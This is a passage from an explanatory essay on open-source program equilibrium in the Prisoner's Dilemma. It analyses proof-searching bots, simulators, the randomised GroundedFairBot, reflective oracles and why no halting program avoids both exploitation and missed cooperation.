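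More generally, the same argument shows that exchanging C and D in both programs of any match also exchanges both of their actions. Two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate for large k, so two copies of CupodBot(k) defect for large k, and we can conclude this without applying Löb's theorem again.

### One match with both errors

CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot defects. DupocBot has therefore missed a cooperator, and CupodBot has accepted an exploiter. DupocBot's owner earns 4 and CupodBot's owner earns 0. Neither program contains a copy of the other, as a diagonal program would, and neither was designed to make the other fail.

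Both programs were searching for proofs of true statements, since CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect. Proofs of both statements exist, but they are too long for the programs to find. One could check every text of up to k symbols and confirm that none is the proof CupodBot is searching for, but writing out this check takes exponentially many symbols.

If DupocBot's limit were large enough to include that check, both programs would cooperate instead. To defect, CupodBot(k) would need a proof, in at most k symbols, that DupocBot's enormous search fails. Such a proof would quickly yield a proof that the proof system has no contradiction up to nearly the length DupocBot searches, and Friedman's lower bound rules out a proof of that this short. CupodBot therefore finds no proof and cooperates. DupocBot can prove this by the long check, so it cooperates too. By the same argument with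 C and D exchanged, both programs defect when CupodBot has the much larger limit.

| Search limits | DupocBot's action | CupodBot's action |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot's is exponentially larger | C | C |
| Equal | D | C |
| CupodBot's is exponentially larger | D | D |

The matches with very unequal limits satisfy the rule. But a designer cannot fix DupocBot by raising its limit from k to a much larger K, because DupocBot(K) still defects against CupodBot(K), which cooperates with it.

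### Proving what one's own action would imply

DupocBot has to prove outright that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". CIMCIC is also unexploitable. When it cooperates, the first half of that statement is true, so the second half must be too.

Exchanging C and D gives DIMDID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I defect, then my opponent defects". By the same reasoning, it never defects against a cooperator. When CIMCIC and DIMDID meet with the same limit, they must play opposite actions. CIMCIC cannot be exploited, so it defects and DIMDID cooperates, which again produces both errors in one match.

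A small change to the condition defeats the program's purpose. Critch and colleagues proposed DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". They intended it to defect only when cooperating would get it exploited, and said that it and CooperateBot would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against CooperateBot and, once k is large enough, against any other given opponent.

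In logic, a statement beginning "if I cooperate" counts as true whenever DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give a proof of the condition, and DIMCID would find that proof and defect. This is the same self-fulfilling pattern as in a match between two CupodBots, so Löb's theorem again implies that DIMCID defects. With a high enough limit, DIMCID defects against any cooperator it meets.

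### Eight programs against one another

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the matches among eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four simulators. DBot, OBot and EBot come from the tournament in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, whose organiser labelled each entry with a letter. The simulators choose their actions as follows:

- TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and otherwise defects.
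- DBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, and otherwise defects.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program like Copier, and defects if it cooperates with neither.

These programs run the opponent against a third program, so they avoid the endless simulation that occurs when two Copiers play each other. For example, when TitForTatBot plays its own copy, it simulates the copy against CooperateBot, and the simulated copy only has to run CooperateBot.

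In the table, the row program's action comes first. DupocBot and CupodBot have the same limit k, and the outcomes hold for every sufficiently large k. An asterisk marks an outcome that depends on an assumption about proof lengths.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
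| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| DBot | D, C | C, D | C, D | D, D | C, D | C, D | C, D* | C, C |
| OBot | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, C | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| EBot | D, C | D, D | C, D | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, D* | C, C |
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C* | D, D | D, C* | C, C | D, C |
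| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, D | D, D |

In a program's row, each "D, C" is a missed cooperator and each "C, D" is an accepted exploiter.

| Program | Missed cooperators | Accepted exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 (DefectBot, DBot, EBot) |
| DefectBot | 2 (CooperateBot, DBot) | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 (DBot, EBot) | 1 (OBot) |
| DBot | 1 (CooperateBot) | 5 (DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot*) |
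| OBot | 3 (TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot) | 0 |
| EBot | 2 (CooperateBot, DBot) | 3 (TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot*) |
| DupocBot | 3 (DBot*, EBot*, CupodBot) | 0 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 1 (DupocBot) |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

The totals agree because the two errors always occur together. Whenever one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector has missed a cooperator and the cooperator has accepted an exploiter. Of the 36 possible pairings, including each program's match against its own copy, 13 are one-sided, 12 end in mutual cooperation and 11 in mutual defection. A program cannot make either error against its own copy, since two copies with the same input return the same action.

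The simulators make mistakes because they judge an opponent by how it plays against a different program. TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot defects against DBot because DBot defects against CooperateBot, although DBot cooperates with TitForTatBot. DBot even cooperates with DefectBot, because DefectBot passes DBot's test by defecting against its own copy.

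### The unsettled matches

The asterisks mark DupocBot's pairings with DBot and EBot. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that its own search of proofs up to k symbols long finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It needs the same fact to prove that EBot cooperates. The bounded consistency problem asks whether this can be proved within k symbols, and the table follows the convention of Duclaux and colleagues that it cannot.

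If it did fit, both pairings would end in mutual cooperation. DupocBot would miss only CupodBot, DBot would accept four exploiters instead of five, and EBot would accept two instead of three. Both totals would fall to 11. DupocBot's match against CupodBot does not depend on the convention, so the table contains both errors either way.

CupodBot handles DBot and EBot correctly. It defects against DefectBot after finding a proof that DefectBot defects, and both simulators respond to that defection by cooperating with CupodBot. CupodBot then only needs to cooperate with them, which it does by default.

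### Why the counts do not rank the programs

CupodBot makes one error and DupocBot makes three, but this difference reflects the choice of opponents. If DupocBot misses a cooperator, exchanging C and D in both programs gives a match in which CupodBot accepts an exploiter, the cooperator's mirror image. DupocBot misses CupodBot, DBot and EBot. The table includes CupodBot's mirror image, which is DupocBot, but not those of DBot and EBot. DBot's mirror image, for instance, cooperates if its opponent defects against CooperateBot and otherwise defects. If we added the two missing programs to the table, CupodBot would accept three exploiters.

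Duclaux and colleagues also give a table with four more programs, including CIMCIC and DIMDID. Under the same convention, DupocBot misses five cooperators in that table and CupodBot accepts two exploiters. Each program's total is 27. The error counts also don't measure mutual cooperation. In the table of eight, DefectBot makes fewer errors than DupocBot but never earns 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, while DupocBot earns it against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and its own copy.

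A zero in the table does not always mean that a program is safe from that error. DupocBot's zero for accepted exploiters and CupodBot's zero for missed cooperators hold against every opponent. OBot's zero for accepted exploiters holds only against these eight, because a program that cooperates with everyone except OBot would pass both of OBot's tests and exploit it.

All eight programs make at least one error, as one might expect from the impossibility theorem. But the table does not prove the theorem, because another program can get all eight opponents right. Let ListBot defect if the opponent's text is exactly that of DefectBot or OBot, and cooperate with everyone else. For large k, the eight programs respond as follows:

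- CooperateBot cooperates, and so does TitForTatBot, because ListBot cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DefectBot defects, and so does OBot, because ListBot defects against DefectBot.
- DBot and EBot cooperate, because ListBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DupocBot cooperates, because a short proof shows that its text is on neither line of ListBot's list.
- CupodBot cooperates, because it cannot prove the false statement that ListBot defects against it.

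ListBot matches all these actions, so it would add a row with no errors. One could write a similar list for many other finite sets of opponents. But the theorem concerns all possible opponents, and ListBot wrongly cooperates with a copy of DefectBot that has one extra space.

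## Copying the opponent with a small chance of stopping first

The diagonal program Y can be sure of reversing U's action only because U is deterministic. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that chooses partly at random. It is Copier with one extra step, a small probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of cooperating without running the opponent at all:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opp_source):
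    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return whatever the opponent returns
               when run on GroundedFairBot.source
```

Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot. It can use fair coin flips for its randomness. If ε is 1/8, for example, it cooperates immediately when the first three flips are all tails. Oesterheld compares the program to TIT-FOR-TAT, but it plays only one round, so it copies the opponent's simulated move instead of a previous one.

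### Why two copies stop

Two copies of GroundedFairBot start the same chain of simulations as two Copiers, but each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.1, the probability that a chain goes beyond 100 levels is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A chain would go on forever only if no program in it ever cooperated immediately, which has probability zero. The average number of levels is 1/ε, or ten in this example, including the program that starts the chain.

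The last program in the chain returns C, and all the others copy it. Both players therefore always cooperate, and only the running time is random. Extra spaces in one program don't change the outcome, because neither program compares texts.

A smaller ε makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.001, it has 1,000 levels on average, and nearly all of them only pass a C along. When Filan suggested in the interview that this was wasteful, Oesterheld agreed and proposed a compiler that would recognise the pattern, draw the chain's length at random and skip the nested runs.

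If simulating one step takes ten steps, each further level of simulation multiplies the running time by ten, while the probability of reaching that level falls by only a tenth when ε = 0.1. The average running time is then infinite, even though the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. GroundedFairBot must therefore be written in a language that lets it execute the opponent's text directly.

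### Cooperation as a probability

Let p be the probability that GroundedFairBot cooperates with a particular opponent, and q the probability that the opponent cooperates with GroundedFairBot. If the opponent halts with probability 1, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

Equivalently, 1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q). With ε = 0.1, GroundedFairBot defects 90% as often as its opponent. When two copies meet, each must defect 90% as often as the other, which is possible only if neither ever defects.

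Copier's equation is p = q. Any shared probability satisfies it when two Copiers play each other, so their code doesn't determine whether they cooperate or defect. If each has a small chance of cooperating first, the only solution is p = q = 1, and both always cooperate. With a small chance of defecting first instead, the only solution would be p = q = 0, and both would always defect.

If an opponent cooperates with probability q, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability q + ε(1 − q), which is at most ε higher. It always cooperates with an opponent that is certain to cooperate, and has only a probability ε of cooperating with one that is certain to defect. A deterministic program that always halts cannot come this close to the rule against every opponent, because it always breaks the rule against its diagonal program.

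### A consistent answer to the contrarian

The contrarian reverses its opponent's simulated answer, so q = 1 − p when it plays GroundedFairBot. Then

p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p) = 1 − (1 − ε)p,

which gives p = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.526 and the contrarian with probability 0.474.

We can check this by following the simulations. GroundedFairBot cooperates at once with probability 0.1. With probability 0.09, it runs the contrarian, which runs a second GroundedFairBot that cooperates at once. The contrarian reverses this C to a D, and the first GroundedFairBot copies the D. With probability 0.081, there are two reversals, so the result is C. GroundedFairBot therefore cooperates whenever the number of reversals is even, which has probability 0.1 + 0.081 + 0.066 + ... ≈ 0.526.

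GroundedFairBot's own diagonal program gives the same numbers, because it reverses GroundedFairBot's answer in the same way.

A fixed point of a map is a value that the map leaves unchanged. Reversal has no fixed point when the only values are C and D, since it turns each into the other. This is why a deterministic U has no consistent answer to its diagonal program. For probabilities, reversal turns x into 1 − x, so 1/2 is a fixed point.

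Any continuous function f that maps probabilities to probabilities has a fixed point. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. Because f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 at some x between 0 and 1, inclusive. In the match with the contrarian, f(x) = 1 − (1 − ε)x, and its fixed point is 1/(2 − ε).

Although the probabilities are consistent, the actions in a particular match may still break the rule. If each program flips its own coins, their actions are independent, with these results for ε = 0.1:

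| GroundedFairBot | Contrarian | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | 24.9% |
| C | D | 27.7% |
| D | C | 22.4% |
| D | D | 24.9% |

The two programs' actions match slightly less than half the time, which is more often than a deterministic program can match its diagonal program. In the other games, GroundedFairBot either cooperates with a program that defects or defects against one that cooperates.

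This improvement disappears if the contrarian can see GroundedFairBot's random numbers. Suppose both programs read the same public list of random numbers, and GroundedFairBot removes the first number before passing the rest to a simulation. The contrarian can run GroundedFairBot on the full list, find out what it will do, and do the opposite. The probabilities are still 0.526 and 0.474, but the actions never match. Randomness therefore protects GroundedFairBot from the diagonal argument only if its opponent cannot reproduce the random choices.

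Removing the first number gives each simulated copy a fresh one. If every copy read the same number, either the first copy would cooperate at once or no copy would ever stop. A random number generator with its starting value written into the program's text would have the same problem.

### What defectors and endless programs can gain

DefectBot earns 4 against GroundedFairBot with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot averages 1.3 and GroundedFairBot averages 0.9.

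We can work out the payoff for any other opponent in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player earns 1, plus 3 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. Against GroundedFairBot, an opponent that cooperates with probability q therefore earns, on average,

1 + 3p − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is less than 2/3, this payoff rises with q, so an opponent does best by cooperating with certainty, which earns 3. If ε is greater than 2/3, DefectBot does better. Two copies of GroundedFairBot therefore form a program equilibrium exactly when ε is positive and at most 2/3. Oesterheld notes that the two programs may have different values of ε, and that one may be zero. An ordinary Copier can therefore be in equilibrium with GroundedFairBot.

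A designer has to balance safety against speed. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers DefectBot's average payoff from 1.3 to 1.03, but lengthens the average chain between two copies from 10 levels to 100.

Against an opponent that never halts, GroundedFairBot cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise still runs forever. If an umpire records D for any program that never answers, the opponent earns 1 + 3ε, the same as DefectBot does. A step limit would make GroundedFairBot always halt, but it would then make the same errors as TimedCopier against slow opponents. So even setting aside its use of randomness, GroundedFairBot is not a counterexample to the impossibility theorem.

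Filan also found it "pretty sad" that GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. In reply, Oesterheld described a similar scheme in which the player, rather than the program, chooses at random, picking from an endless list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the first, the third cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot earns 4 if the player picked CooperateBot, but the second program simulates that match and defects in response. Exploiting CooperateBot can therefore lower the opponent's expected payoff when CooperateBot might be one choice from such a list.

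### When a program runs several simulations

GroundedFairBot never starts more than one simulation itself. In a three-player game, a program might want to simulate both of its opponents. Suppose it stops at once with probability ε and otherwise starts two simulations, and that its opponents do the same. Let h be the probability that such a program halts. It halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

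h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), is the correct one. The probability that the program halts with simulations nested at most t levels deep is ε for t = 0, which is less than ε/(1 − ε). Allowing more levels raises this probability but never takes it past ε/(1 − ε). For example, when ε = 0.1, the program halts with probability 1/9.

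*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves a general version of this result. If programs of this kind each start more than one simulation on average, they have a positive probability of never halting. With two simulations and ε = 1/2, the average is exactly one. The programs then halt with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite.

A program with several opponents can sometimes simulate just one of them, chosen at random. In the paper's example, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points. If every program copies a randomly chosen opponent, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for positive ε up to 1/3. Copying a random opponent does not work in games where a player has to know who defected first.

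The paper's own solution makes all the simulations stop at the same depth. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. Find the first number on the list that is below ε.
2. If it is at the very start of the list, choose an action without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, simulate the players, giving them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front, up to the number found in step 1.
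4. Choose an action based on what the simulated players did.

Each simulated program starts closer to the number that will stop it. If T numbers come before that one, the simulations can go at most T levels deep, no matter how many there are at each level. The programs halt with probability 1 even if they use different values of ε, because a number below the smallest ε stops all of them.

The other players still halt if one player uses a quite different program, as long as that program never simulates itself against the actual players, starts only finitely many simulations of them, halts whenever those simulations do, and passes on the same list with at most a fixed number of entries removed. The contrarian meets these conditions because it runs its opponent once on the full list.

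Although the programs halt with probability 1, their average running time is infinite if at least two of them have an ε below 1/2, because the number of simulations at least doubles at each level. Most of these simulations are repeats, so the average time becomes finite if the programs store and reuse each result. It then grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the programs can quickly choose an action from the results.

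These halting results hold whether the programs share a list or each has a private one. But with private lists, players may have trouble punishing a defector together, because a defection may show up in one player's simulations and not in another's. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this by having the players watch a joint simulation before they act. The simulated players watch another simulation, and a small chance of failure at each stage prevents an infinite regress.

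### Reflective oracles

The contrarian reverses the result of a single run. A more dangerous opponent would work out GroundedFairBot's probability of cooperating, p, and defect if p is above 1/2 and cooperate if it is below. If this threshold contrarian always cooperated, p would be 1, so its rule would require it to defect. If it always defected, p would be ε, so for a small ε its rule would require it to cooperate. Its response jumps between the two actions at p = 1/2, so the fixed-point argument for continuous maps does not apply.

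The threshold contrarian could try to estimate p by running GroundedFairBot three times and taking the majority. The contrarian's probability of cooperating would then change smoothly with p. But each GroundedFairBot runs the opponent with probability 0.9, and each opponent runs three more GroundedFairBots, so each GroundedFairBot leads to 2.7 more on average. GroundedFairBot therefore halts only about 10% of the time in this match, nearly always because it cooperates immediately.

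Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an imaginary device that would give such programs consistent probabilities. Programs may flip coins and ask the device questions of the form "Does program M return C with probability greater than r?", where M may itself consult the device. (The paper uses 1 and 0 instead of C and D.) If M is sure to halt with probability 1, a reflective oracle answers according to three rules:

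- It always answers yes if the probability is greater than r.
- It always answers no if the probability is less than r.
- It may answer at random if the probability is exactly r.

Suppose the threshold contrarian asks the oracle whether p, the probability that GroundedFairBot cooperates with it, is greater than 1/2. It defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if the answer is no. With ε = 0.1, always answering yes would make p equal to 0.1, and always answering no would make it 1, so both answers would be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer at random, which it may do only if p is exactly 1/2. It answers yes with probability 5/9, so the threshold contrarian cooperates with probability 4/9, and p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1/2.

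The random answers fill in the jump at 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can do this for all programs at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps that allow a range of values at some points, as the oracle's rules do when the probability is exactly r. The paper also extends the rules to programs that may never halt. The oracle must answer yes if M returns C with probability greater than r, and no if M returns D with probability greater than 1 − r. It may answer either way about a program that is certain to run forever.

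Consistency alone does not produce cooperation. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if each player uses the oracle to choose whichever action earns more, given what the others do, the players always reach a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Two Copiers that used the oracle to learn each other's probability of cooperating could end up with any shared probability, depending on which reflective oracle they used. If each had even a small chance of cooperating before it copied, both would cooperate under every such oracle.

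No ordinary program can replace the oracle, even if it flips coins. Suppose a program O followed the oracle's rules and answered every question with probability 1. We could remove its randomness by trying sequences of coin flips, with longer and longer time limits, until one led to an answer. If we ask about a deterministic program M that returns C or D, with r = 1/2, that answer must be correct, because O has no chance of being wrong and any finite sequence of flips has a positive probability. The result would be a deterministic program that always halts and correctly predicts every deterministic program that returns C or D. But a program could run this predictor on its own text and return the opposite of the prediction, so O cannot exist.

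A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs would not be enough either, because a program could use it to predict any ordinary program but not every program that consults the device.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies. This means that a computer can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right answer, although there may be no way to tell how close the current guess is.

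Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to answer a finite list of questions. The programs in the questions must always halt and may ask the oracle only questions from the list, up to a fixed number of times. The method turns the list into a finite game in which some of the players stand for the questions. In any Nash equilibrium, those players' probabilities are the oracle's probabilities of answering yes, so an algorithm that finds Nash equilibria also finds the answers. GroundedFairBot's match against the threshold contrarian involves one question, asked at most once per run, and the corresponding game has three players.

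## Adding more cooperation schemes to one program

Two designers who both want to cooperate may choose different methods, with one searching for proofs and the other simulating. Oesterheld examined FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot, which all cooperate with their own copies. Any two of them also cooperate with each other, provided that GroundedFairBot's ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot's test is slightly looser than in the original. Each pair is a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 3 on average against any of the four. Earlier papers had covered some of the pairs, and Oesterheld added PrudentBot against CIMCIC and GroundedFairBot against the other three.

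MIRROR, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, defects against all four. Three of them defect in return, and the fourth, GroundedFairBot, cooperates only with probability ε.

### Why the four programs cooperate

Suppose FairBot plays against GroundedFairBot, which cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent does. Let g be the statement "GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot".

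1. If PA proves g, FairBot cooperates, because that is how FairBot works.
2. If FairBot cooperates, g is true, because GroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's C.
3. PA can prove both of these facts, so it proves "if g is provable, then g is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves g. FairBot therefore cooperates, and so does GroundedFairBot.

PA has no axioms about chance, so Oesterheld treats the coin flips as an extra input, an infinite string of zeros and ones. The proof then has only two cases, the strings that make GroundedFairBot cooperate immediately and the strings that don't.

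The match between CIMCIC and GroundedFairBot is even simpler because it doesn't require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC cooperates because it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates", which follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code.

When the search for proofs has no length limit, CIMCIC's condition for cooperating is equivalent to FairBot's, although it looks weaker. FairBot needs a proof that the opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC needs only a proof that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. Suppose PA proves "if CIMCIC cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". PA also proves that this proof exists and that CIMCIC cooperates when there is such a proof. So PA proves that CIMCIC cooperates, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it also proves that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does.

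A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* reports a more general result about programs whose condition for cooperating depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats them, without nesting one "PA proves" inside another. Every such program that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself has a condition equivalent to FairBot's. This makes it less surprising that FairBot and CIMCIC are compatible despite their different definitions.

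When proof length is limited, the extra steps take up symbols, so a proof that fits for one program may not fit for the other. Critch and colleagues proved that CIMCIC(k) still cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot(k) when k is large. Duclaux and colleagues found that PrudentBot(k)'s match against CIMCIC(k) depends on the bounded consistency problem, as do its matches against DupocBot(k) and a copy of itself.

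To cooperate with GroundedFairBot, PrudentBot needs a looser test, because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and GroundedFairBot passes if θ is no more than 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates with GroundedFairBot. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 defects and earns 1.3 on average, while GroundedFairBot earns 0.9.

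The looser test also admits programs that cooperate too freely, which the test was meant to exclude. When ε is 2/3, θ can be at most 1/3, so PrudentBot would accept a program that provably cooperates with it but also cooperates with DefectBot two times out of three.

### Many tests are still one program

A designer might combine several schemes in one program that cooperates if any of its tests succeeds. One test could look for a proof, another simulate the opponent for a million steps, and a third check the opponent's text against an approved list.

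If each test always halts, a program that runs a fixed number of them one after another also always halts. It is therefore one of the programs U for which we can write a diagonal program, and it fails the rule like any other. The designer could even supply an endless list of tests and let the length of the opponent's text determine how many to run. That is still a single program that always halts. (GroundedFairBot can't serve as one of the tests without a time limit, since it may run forever when its opponent does.)

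The owner of an unexploitable U earns 4 against the diagonal program and may be quite happy with that error. The following opponent, R, is more troublesome for the owner. Here U is any deterministic program that always halts:

```
def R(opp_source):
    if U(R.source) == C:
        return D
    else:
        return whatever the opponent returns when run on R.source
```

Suppose U is unexploitable. If U cooperated with R, R would defect and exploit it, so U must defect. R therefore never executes its first "return" line. Against every opponent, it runs its last line and copies the opponent's move. It copies U's defection, and both owners earn 1.

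R cooperates with CooperateBot, defects against DefectBot and matches the action of any other program that halts against it. Two copies of R would simulate each other forever, as two Copiers do, but U always halts, so this doesn't affect the match with U. U defects against R, even though R cooperates with every program that cooperates with it. R defects too, so U hasn't broken the rule, but the two programs have failed to cooperate.

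U's owner could have earned 3 by submitting a program that is the same as U except that it cooperates with R. R would have found that U defects and then copied the new program's C. This is true even though D is the best action available to U itself, since R defects against U whatever U does. If U cooperates, R defects by its first line, and if U defects, R copies the defection.

The example of DupocBot(k) shows that R may need to differ only slightly from an acceptable opponent. For large k, DupocBot(k) cooperates with the plain Copier, by the same argument as for FairBot and GroundedFairBot. The R built from DupocBot(k) is a Copier that first runs a check, which never changes its action. Since R doesn't cooperate with DupocBot(k), DupocBot(k) cannot prove that it does.

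If U is exploitable, it may instead cooperate with R and earn 0. Not every exploitable program does this. CupodBot(k) cooperates by default, but there is a short proof that R defects against it, since R defects in both cases. For large k, CupodBot(k) finds this proof and defects. No deterministic program that always halts can earn more than 1 against its own R.

### Two rounds of repairs

The obvious repair is to add R to the list of approved texts. Call the original unexploitable program U0 and its copier R0. The extended program is:

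```
def U1(opp_source):
    if opp_source == R0.source:
        return C
    else:
        return U0(opp_source)
```

U1 cooperates with R0. R0 first runs U0 on its own text and gets D, then runs U1 on its own text, gets C and copies it. Both owners now earn 3.

But U1 also always halts, so we can build a new copier, R1, that uses U1 in place of U0. R1's text is not on the list, so U1 gives it the same answer that U0 would. That answer cannot be C, because R1 would then defect against everyone, including U0, even though U0 cooperates with R1. So U1 defects against R1, and R1 copies the defection.

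In the second round, the designer adds R1 to the list and gets U2. U1 defects against R1, so R1 runs U2, gets C and cooperates. U2 also has a copier, R2, and the argument from the first round applies again. R2 is not on the list, and if U0 cooperated with it, R2 would defect against everyone and exploit U0.

| | R0 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| U1 | C, C | D, D | D, D |
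| U2 | C, C | C, C | D, D |

Each repair wins one more partner, and the next copier is always out of reach.

Since all these copiers follow one pattern, the designer could approve the whole series R0, R1, R2 and so on in a single step. A program can check whether a text belongs to the series by generating the copiers in order until they are longer than the text. UAll, the program with this check added, cooperates with every copier in the series. It always halts, so it has its own copier. That copier contains UAll, so it is not in the series, and UAll defects against it for the same reason as before.

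The designer could make the program recognise any copier, whatever program V it is built from. The program should cooperate with the copier if V defects against the copier, which it could check by running V. This check doesn't work when V is the designer's own program, because the program would have to run itself to find out what it is about to do, and that run would start another. A program that must halt has to stop at some point and give an answer, and the copier built from it responds to that answer.

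For DupocBot(k), raising the search limit works as well as a list. With a large enough limit K, DupocBot(K) can prove that DupocBot(k) defects against R, and hence that R will act as a copier. By the argument from Löb's theorem, DupocBot(K) and R then cooperate with each other. However, DupocBot(K) still defects against its own copier.

### How an added scheme can let in exploiters

U1 has a flaw that does not show up in its match against R0. A program called OnlyU0 cooperates with U0's exact text and defects against everything else. If U0 is DupocBot(k) with a large k, it can easily prove that OnlyU0 cooperates with it, since the proof only requires comparing two texts. U0 therefore cooperates with OnlyU0, and both owners earn 3.

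Now the designer replaces U0 with U1. OnlyU0 is not on U1's list, so U1 plays whatever U0 would play against it. U0 finds a proof that OnlyU0 cooperates with U0 and returns C. But OnlyU0 defects, because its opponent is now U1. The change raises the owner's payoff against R0 from 1 to 3 and lowers it against OnlyU0 from 3 to 0. U1 is therefore exploitable, although U0 was not and the only program on U1's list never exploits anyone.

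Barasz and colleagues describe the same flaw in a program they call JustBot:

```
def JustBot(opp_source):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C when run on FairBot.source":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot cooperates under exactly this condition, so JustBot takes the same action as FairBot against every opponent. But FairBot checks how the opponent treats FairBot itself, whereas JustBot checks how the opponent treats FairBot, which isn't playing in JustBot's game. JustBot therefore cooperates with a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, even though that program defects against JustBot.

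Only an opponent that looks at more than behaviour can exploit JustBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can, since modal agents treat programs with provably identical behaviour alike. In the comments on *Is there only one FairBot?*, one reader asked what was "just" about cooperating with those who cooperate with FairBot, and thought that the test should use CooperateBot instead. Even a modal agent could exploit that version, by provably cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against the changed JustBot.

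TrollBot, from the same paper by Barasz and colleagues, is a modal agent of this kind. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot always cooperates, so TrollBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, and the reader's version of JustBot would cooperate with TrollBot. But that version of JustBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot would defect against it.

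A password is a cruder scheme with the same weakness. In a tournament Filan entered, many programs cooperated if the opponent's text contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which programs looked for particular words. As far as he remembered, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Tests that refer to the whole program

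To repair U1, the designer has to make each test ask about the program that is actually playing:

```
def Combined(opp_source):
    if opp_source is on the approved list:
        return C
    if some proof of at most k symbols shows that
       "the opponent returns C when run on Combined.source":
        return C
    return D
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets Combined refer to its own full text, including its list. OnlyU0 defects against Combined, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and Combined defects too. This is safe, but Combined's owner earns 1 against OnlyU0, whereas U0's owner earned 3. No extension of U0 can keep OnlyU0 as a partner, because every extension changes U0's text.

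If every test succeeds only when the opponent cooperates with Combined, then Combined is unexploitable however many tests it has. Extra tests don't prevent proof-based cooperation either. Critch's result about differently written programs applies to any two G-fair programs. A program is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Such a proof is sufficient but not necessary, so a G-fair program may also cooperate for other reasons. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates.

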